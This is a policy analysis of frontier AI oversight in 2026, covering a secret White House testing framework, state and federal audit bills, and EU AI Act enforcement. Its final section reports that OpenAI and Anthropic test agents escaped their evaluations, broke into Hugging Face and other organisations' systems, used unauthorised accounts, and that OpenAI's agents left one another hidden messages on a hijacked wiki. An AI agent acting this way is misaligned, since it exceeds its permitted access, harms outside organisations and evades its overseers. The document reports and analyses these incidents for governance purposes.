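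The White House refused to publish the framework, though it acknowledged that the text was not classified. Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document was still evolving. On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis. It sued on 1 September, after none of the agencies had produced any records.

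### Can a secret standard be common?

Outsiders cannot check that a standard is the same for every developer if they cannot read its requirements.

Over the summer, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two best models for 19 days, and OpenAI spent 13 days in a limited preview. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said on 21 July it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. Perhaps the three companies' models posed different risks, or perhaps officials treated the companies differently. A published rule would let rivals, courts and Congress compare each decision with the text.

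The companies that have read the framework are only slightly better placed. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer may learn its own result but not its rival's. Because "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition, officials also have a lot of discretion over who is covered. Protect Democracy adds that a company left out cannot find out why. Nolan reports that makers of open models fear customers will prefer closed ones that seem to have government approval.

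The government has good reason to keep some of this secret. If the tests were public, developers could train their models to do well on them, and hostile governments could learn which abilities worry US officials most. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The government could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the grounds for delaying a release without revealing any test questions.

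### What the companies chose

| Step | How free were the companies to refuse? |
|---|---|
| Testing agreements, August 2024 | Free; most developers did not sign one |
| Testing agreements, May 2026 | Largely free, though the White House was reportedly considering pre-clearance |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not free to keep serving foreign users; Anthropic decided to cut off everyone else |
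| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Free on paper, two weeks after the action against Anthropic |
| August framework | Free on paper; The Next Web had reported in July that companies could decline without penalty |

Only the 2024 agreements are good evidence that companies will accept government testing without pressure. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the August discussions who said companies were cooperating to stay in the government's "good graces". That motive would disappear under an administration with no interest in testing.

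The companies' objections are more revealing, because they had little to gain by annoying the White House. OpenAI submitted its models for testing but objected to waiting for permission to release them. Earlier in the year, Altman had told Congress that he preferred funding for testing infrastructure to a formal approval regime. The industry officials who wanted a 14-day window were also trying to limit delay. The companies seem much more willing to let the government examine a model than to let it hold one back, which matters for the bills in Congress that would make testing compulsory.

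Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a developer or its government decided to withhold a model from testing. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and described Anthropic as having declined for the second time in a month. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing American models. The companies may therefore have been following a government order when they appeared to refuse.

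### Release or internal use?

The order's access period counts back from a planned release, so a model that a company never meant to release would not trigger it, even though the order applies to models "under development", a phrase that could include internal systems. At the August meeting, officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible.

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when outside partners received it on 7 April. If the framework had existed then and Anthropic had used the full 30 days, the government would have received the model on 8 March, after 12 days of internal use. The government would probably have received a late version, but earlier versions caused nearly all the severe incidents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also running partly on an unreleased model.

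One reported term might also restrict how developers use their own models. According to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company would have to limit its use of its best model for up to a month, a considerable sacrifice if it relies on that model to write its code. But "employees" could also mean government employees, and outsiders can't tell which without the text.

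The June directive against Anthropic applied inside the company, because its ban on foreign nationals explicitly included Anthropic's own employees. Commerce can therefore affect internal systems at very short notice. The directive determined who could use the models but did not check how the remaining staff used them.

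## What companies did when audit laws came to a vote

By early December 2026, Congress had three bills before it that would require outside checks on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, welcome them as a sign that politicians have moved from vague statements to concrete bill text. None has come to a vote, but the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois passed four frontier AI bills between 2024 and 2026, and developers had to take positions on particular clauses. All four bills contained an audit requirement at some stage, but only the Illinois bill became law with the requirement still in it.

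### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, its developer could have trained and evaluated it but could not have used it for any other purpose, even internally.

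A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a billion-dollar training run, the first fine could have reached $100 million.

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but in August 2024 it opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that frontier AI was a matter for Congress and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. He added that leaving California would not exempt a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, and that it mostly required the large labs to do the testing they had already promised.

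Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta was especially worried that a developer who published a model's weights could become liable for what strangers did with them. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it.

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It objected mainly to a proposed new state agency and to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Wiener dropped the agency, removed criminal penalties for perjury, softened the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. The amended bill kept the audits and the 72-hour deadline. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by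 size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

Anthropic's letters show that it was willing to accept a yearly audit two years before it proposed one. They also show that it negotiated away most of the state's power to act before harm occurred, though in June 2026 it asked Congress to create a similar power. Amodei's explanation that the risks were still unclear in 2024 accounts for the change, but it also means that the company's support for a strict rule may depend on how dangerous it thinks AI is at the time.

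### SB 53 and the internal-use report

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the fight over SB 1047 was part of the reason later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this pattern. A July 2025 version would have required annual audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

The law Newsom signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have reached $100 million.

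Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI did not formally oppose it, but in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Several trade associations fought the bill. OpenAI and Meta spoke well of the bill after Newsom signed it.

Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, had a dispute with OpenAI that summer. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that OpenAI had used its lawsuit with Musk to serve him with a subpoena demanding, among other things, his private messages about the bill. He called this intimidation. OpenAI replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that the company wanted to know who was funding the group.

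An unusual clause in SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for large developers to "confidentially submit summaries of any assessments" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Developers must submit a summary every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

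The public doesn't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. The public can read the developer's framework, in which the company has to explain how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. From 2027, the public can also read a yearly state report on safety incidents, with the companies' names removed.

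Suppose a developer lets 2,000 engineers use an unreleased model for three months. It runs a few tests, concludes that the risk is low, and sends the state a two-page summary saying so. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but it is not required to review this summary. No one from outside the company looks at the tests, asks which models they left out, or checks whether the engineers had switched the monitoring off. And because the developer has to summarise "any" assessments it carries out, a company that carries out few has little to report.

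The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report a serious danger. So an employee who knew that the two pages were wrong could tell the attorney general. This works only if someone inside the company knows and is willing to speak.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, describes the law as one that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. That description is generous for internal use, because the law gives the government a way to receive reports but no inspector to check them. The report concedes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

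### The RAISE Act

An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also required yearly outside audits, but the version the legislature passed in June 2025 did not. That version still prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

Anthropic took no official position at the time. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and that multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the state senate, said this criticism was misplaced because he had written the bill to exclude small companies. The text supported him on this point, since it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

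Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace much of it with language modelled on SB 53. The changes removed the ban on dangerous deployments and cut the fines to a tenth of their earlier level. They kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which makes New York's law stricter than California's in that respect. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and called for a federal law.

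### SB 315

Illinois moved much faster. Legislators announced SB 315's terms on 13 May 2026, and the state senate passed the bill eight days later by 52 votes to 5, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The House vote was 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July.

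CNHI reports that industry lobbyists had encouraged legislators to match the California and New York laws to create a "de facto" national standard. Lawyers disagree about whether this worked. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created one, because developers operate in all of them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as another piece in a patchwork. The first view seems right on disclosure. Illinois is alone in requiring audits, but a company that has to let an auditor in for Illinois has already borne most of the cost of doing so for everyone.

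Illinois legislators made late amendments to the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the amendments clarified who may serve as an auditor, what the audit should contain and how to protect proprietary information. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens cannot sue. Only the attorney general can seek fines, of up to $3 million per violation.

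A company must publish a framework that covers risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so the yearly audit should cover whatever the company has promised about its internal systems. That is more than California or New York requires. No company has yet had to give an auditor anything under the law, because the first audits are more than a year away.

| Bill | Outside audit | Internal use | Incident reports | Maximum fine |
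|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Yearly from 2026 | No use beyond training and testing if the risk is unreasonable | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Removed; would have begun in 2030 | Confidential summary, normally every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Removed before passage | Regular summary to the state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
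| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Yearly from 2028 | Part of the audited framework | Required | $3 million |

### What an objection can show

Amodei has since said that, to pass, a bill needed at least one large company besides Anthropic to stay neutral. If he is right, Anthropic's support for a modest bill is weak evidence of how strict a law it would accept, because the company may have been asking for as much as it thought could pass.

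The record partly supports him. Two legislatures passed strict bills over the objections of large companies, so bills could pass without the companies staying neutral. But Newsom vetoed one of those bills and Hochul weakened the other. SB 53, which OpenAI tried to soften without opposing outright, became law as the legislature had passed it. Four bills are too few to establish a rule, and the governors gave other reasons for their decisions. But the sponsors, Wiener and Gounardes, both thought that companies were attacking bills for things the bills did not do, which suggests that better behaviour from the companies, Anthropic included, might have preserved more of the text.

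A company that opposes an audit law may dislike the drafting, the fact that a state is passing it, or the audit itself. Its letter to the governor can look much the same in all three cases. The company's response after the sponsor removes its stated objection is better evidence of its reason.

Anthropic passes this test on audits. Illinois clarified the rules on auditors and trade secrets but kept the audit requirement, and by then Anthropic was publicly asking for a similar federal requirement. Its objection appears to have been to the drafting. OpenAI argued in 2024 that states should leave the matter to Congress, so the fair test is how it responds when Congress proposes the same clause.

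People with nothing to hide from an auditor may still oppose an audit bill for other reasons. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called a federal draft in June 2026 the best frontier safety framework proposed so far. He still judged it worse than nothing as written, because it would have overridden so many state laws (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). A count of supporters and opponents would have grouped him with a company that wanted no audits at all.

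Some companies' positions are hard to determine. In federal lobbying disclosures, companies name the bills they discussed but do not have to say which side they took. A company can also stay quiet and let a trade association oppose a bill. Google and Meta are members of NetChoice, which has opposed compulsory audits.

### Money in elections

Political spending is stronger evidence of a position than a letter because it costs more. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In November 2025 the group chose its first target, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York assembly and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions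 of dollars into its own groups, including one for state races in California.

Anthropic funded the opposing side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In their newsletter, Hashim, Irwin and Ford expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what the two sides spent on the 2026 midterms.

Anthropic's costly donation fits its public position. OpenAI's statements are harder to reconcile with its president's spending. The company welcomed the final RAISE Act while Leading the Future, a group Brockman helped fund, was trying to defeat Bores, who wrote it. The group says it wants one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws, so a donor could in principle want strict federal audits and still pay to defeat Bores. But whatever the donors think of audits, a campaign like this also shows other state legislators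 that an AI safety bill may hurt their careers.

### The FRONTIER Act

Bullock was criticising a draft of the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft combined audits, incident reports and fines with a three-year override of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the sponsors turned its safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

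The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require two layers of outside checks. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework is good enough, which no state law requires.

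The bill explicitly applies these checks to internal use. Verifiers would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A company could impose narrow security rules to protect its secrets, but the verifier would have to describe any material limit on access in its report. This is a workable form of managed access. The verifier would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not negotiate over the wording first. METR had no such protection when it studied four developers early in 2026.

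The standard itself is much looser, since a developer passes if its models' anticipated benefits outweigh their catastrophic risk. Careful verifiers could disagree completely about that, and a very profitable model might pass despite being quite dangerous. Each verifier would also propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, subject to federal minimum requirements. Developers choose their verifiers, so two rivals could face quite different tests under the same law. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. That would discourage leniency, though perhaps only after something had gone wrong.

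Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, defends this design in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases. He argues that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers will keep up better. But developers could choose the most lenient verifier, so much depends on how strictly the Commerce Department licenses verifiers.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and would have to state whether it involved internal use. The definition of such an incident includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft left this out. Companies would also send the government a regular summary of risks from internal use, as in California, but here an official would have to review it.

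Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, so refusing a verifier access for 90 days could cost a company up to $90 million. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by much the same casualty and damage thresholds as in Anthropic's leaked draft.

On 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers at a meeting that the company supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. By supporting audits in a pending bill, OpenAI went further than it had in its June blueprint, where it called for them in general terms.

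This tested the position in OpenAI's 2024 letter, and the company did support the clause once it was federal. But the July bill would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. OpenAI may have wanted the audits, the override, or both, and because it supported "parts of" the bill, it can choose later which parts to back.

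### The Senate in September

The September incidents and Amodei's call for a slowdown put pressure on Congress to act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" and that the law should require independent monitors at every company (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

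Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on 15 September, and President Trump still opposed regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. On 29 September, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required reviews of advanced AI. Six companies signed the White House accord the same day.

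A president who opposed regulation and a divided Senate are enough to explain the bill's failure, so the timing alone doesn't show that the companies preferred the accord and killed the bill. However, the signers had an unusually good opportunity to ask for a law, because they had Trump's attention on the day of the vote, and their text did not ask for one.

### Three bills in December

The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The bills differ on who checks the models and what a model has to pass.

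Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps the private verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, also relies on private verifiers but would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards before internal or external deployment. It is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She wants "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work and room for states to add safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

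The SAFE draft avoids two common objections to private audits, because the company neither picks nor pays its evaluator. It also makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Khan had argued that the other duties in OpenAI's blueprint needed liability to have real consequences, but that the blueprint reduced it to a single principle. The draft's main weakness is that most measures would take 18 months to start, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

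The bill would reach further into developers' internal systems than any earlier one. Its boldest clause would let the government require developers to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The government could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Hashim and colleagues don't report any company's position on the three bills, and two of the texts were only days old. But the SAFE draft is close to what two companies say they want. It has versions of most of the measures Amodei has promised to support, including embedded evaluators and speed limits, and it would make limits like those OpenAI proposed on 30 November legally binding.

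Because the three federal bills would not preempt state law, they test companies' willingness to accept verification better than anything companies have faced so far. A developer that opposed state audit laws only because it wanted a single national rule will have to decide whether to support federal verification without one. It already has a reason to hesitate, because California would remain free to pass the Assure Act, proposed there in December. The act would place outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

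## European Union rules and the AI agents that escaped company tests

The European Union already has a binding law on the most capable AI models, while the US Congress is still debating one. The AI Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break them. Less than two weeks before the fining power began, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic soon disclosed similar incidents. The Commission is now considering formal investigations, but some lawyers think the Act does not apply to a company's internal tests.

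### Duties for the most capable models

The Act has a special category for general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale. A model falls into it by default if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the same threshold that Anthropic used in its June framework. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a repost of a Commission press release, lists the risks that developers must address, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

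1. test the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from a model's development;
3. report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
4. protect the models and the hardware they run on.

Article 55 leaves the details open. Independent experts filled in many of them in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show compliance in some other way.

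OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code that summer. Anthropic said the code reflected principles of transparency and accountability it had long supported. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, especially if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

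xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign at all. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond what the Act required.

Signing the full code is fairly weak evidence that a company welcomes verification, because the Act already bound the company and signing made its dealings with the Commission more predictable. xAI's choice is more informative, since the company plainly disliked much of the code yet accepted the chapter on outside evaluation and incident reports. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret, because Kaplan objected to the code as a whole and did not say whether Meta would have accepted the safety chapter alone.

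### What signatories promise

Before a signatory puts one of these models on the market, it must normally have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to running its own tests. The code makes an exception if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators in good time and could not appoint any. The developer appoints the evaluators, as in most of the American proposals.

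The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was probably involved. The Next Web points out that there is no obvious deadline when a model misbehaves without causing measurable damage.

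The code partly covers models that are not yet on the market. Signatories promise to assess risks and track serious incidents throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at chosen points during development, so the code applies before release if a company is preparing a model for sale. It is less clear how far the code covers a research model that the company never intends to sell, because the most demanding steps, the outside evaluation and a full report to the AI Office, are tied to when a model goes on the market.

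### The Commission's powers

For the first year, the Commission oversaw duties that it had few means of enforcing. It planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*.

Companies' cooperation that year was voluntary, and it varied. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic declined to meet with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the risks of Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It did offer the agency access to the model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access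 to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order a company to take specific measures. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering, as Euractiv explains in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its main duties, giving incomplete answers or refusing to take the measures ordered.

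A developer with annual sales of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million, while Illinois can seek at most $3 million per violation. The Commission's enforcement is limited more by its staffing than by the size of its fines. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company did not yet know whose agent it was.

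OpenAI traced the activity to its own models on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and disclosed it publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) first attributed the activity to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", both of which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. A week later it added that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

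On 26 August OpenAI published a much fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report. In July the company had said that its security team discovered the activity internally, but it now said that one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company opened a security incident on 5 July, made some repairs and resumed testing. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

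OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response and that the protections around its products did not extend to this test. Its monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if they had been running.

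METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the intrusion but not the sightings in May, the alert in June or the decision to carry on. The public has only OpenAI's account of those events, which matter most in judging whether the company managed its risks properly.

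### The warnings that executives passed over

Months before the escape, two OpenAI employees warned by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models closely enough during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), whose reporters saw the emails. Executives dismissed the warnings, replying that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said the company then added no further controls, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the investigation.

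An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and has slowed some of its AI development. His statement does not contradict the account of the emails. OpenAI's August report describes a failure to pass warnings from one team to another, which is less damaging than the explanation that executives received a warning and put the schedule first. Both could be true, since the emails and the May sightings were separate events. An investigator with the right to demand the company's records could establish how much the executives knew.

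### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and left one another about 18,000 messages there over roughly two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks when the company confirmed it on 5 September, only after Reuters had reported it. The August account of Hugging Face had not mentioned the wiki.

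Two days after the confirmation, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the hijacked German website. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes him as warning that such reports "are not just a tick-box". He would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires, or only once the story was about to come out. OpenAI called for common industry standards on reporting such events and promised its own disclosure framework within weeks.

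### What Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The earliest was in April. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents.

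On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular, which ran the test environments with it, about the incidents and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude had got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were not. It said it was talking to METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts.

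Anthropic looked for incidents that nobody had reported and published what it found within a week, which compares well with OpenAI's handling of the wiki. But it had missed the first incident for about three months, and might have kept missing it if a rival had said nothing. Its post does not mention notifying any regulator.

| Incident | Company aware | Public aware | Report to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
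| German wiki, spring 2026 (OpenAI) | Weeks before confirming it | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, after a press report | Yes; filing date not public |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 (OpenAI) | First signs in late May; link established on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Yes, according to Euractiv; filing date not public |
| Three organisations, from April 2026 (Anthropic) | 23–24 July | 30 July | None that Anthropic has announced |

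If the five-day deadline applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic had until 29 July to report its three incidents. Neither company cited a legal duty to disclose in its first public post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, but it is unclear whether every part of the Act that might have required a notification applies to a test.

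### The Commission's questions

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received formal requests for information. She did not name them. The Commission asked how the developers prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release.

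In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests about their escaped agents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. A company that volunteers information chooses what to include, and here the regulator thought both companies had left out too much.

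On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, monitorability and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Its 60 members include Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The same day, Virkkunen said that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, as The News International reported in *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her statement implies that she thinks the Act covers AI systems that are still inside a developer's laboratory.

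Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. Officially, it had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies. According to 杨, Google and Meta have also disclosed escapes, but the reported plans do not mention either company.

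### Does the research exemption cover the escapes?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing or development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Anselm Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption covers the incident, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. The duty to report serious incidents doesn't apply either, because it falls on providers of models that are already on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural, since companies run their most demanding tests before release.

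The Act's preamble supports him. It says the duties for general-purpose models should apply once a model is on the market, but not to a model used for purely internal processes. But this exemption holds only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. An internal model that writes much of the code for a company's products might not meet the first condition, and one that breaks into other people's databases might not meet the second. The preamble guides courts in reading the Act but cannot override its articles.

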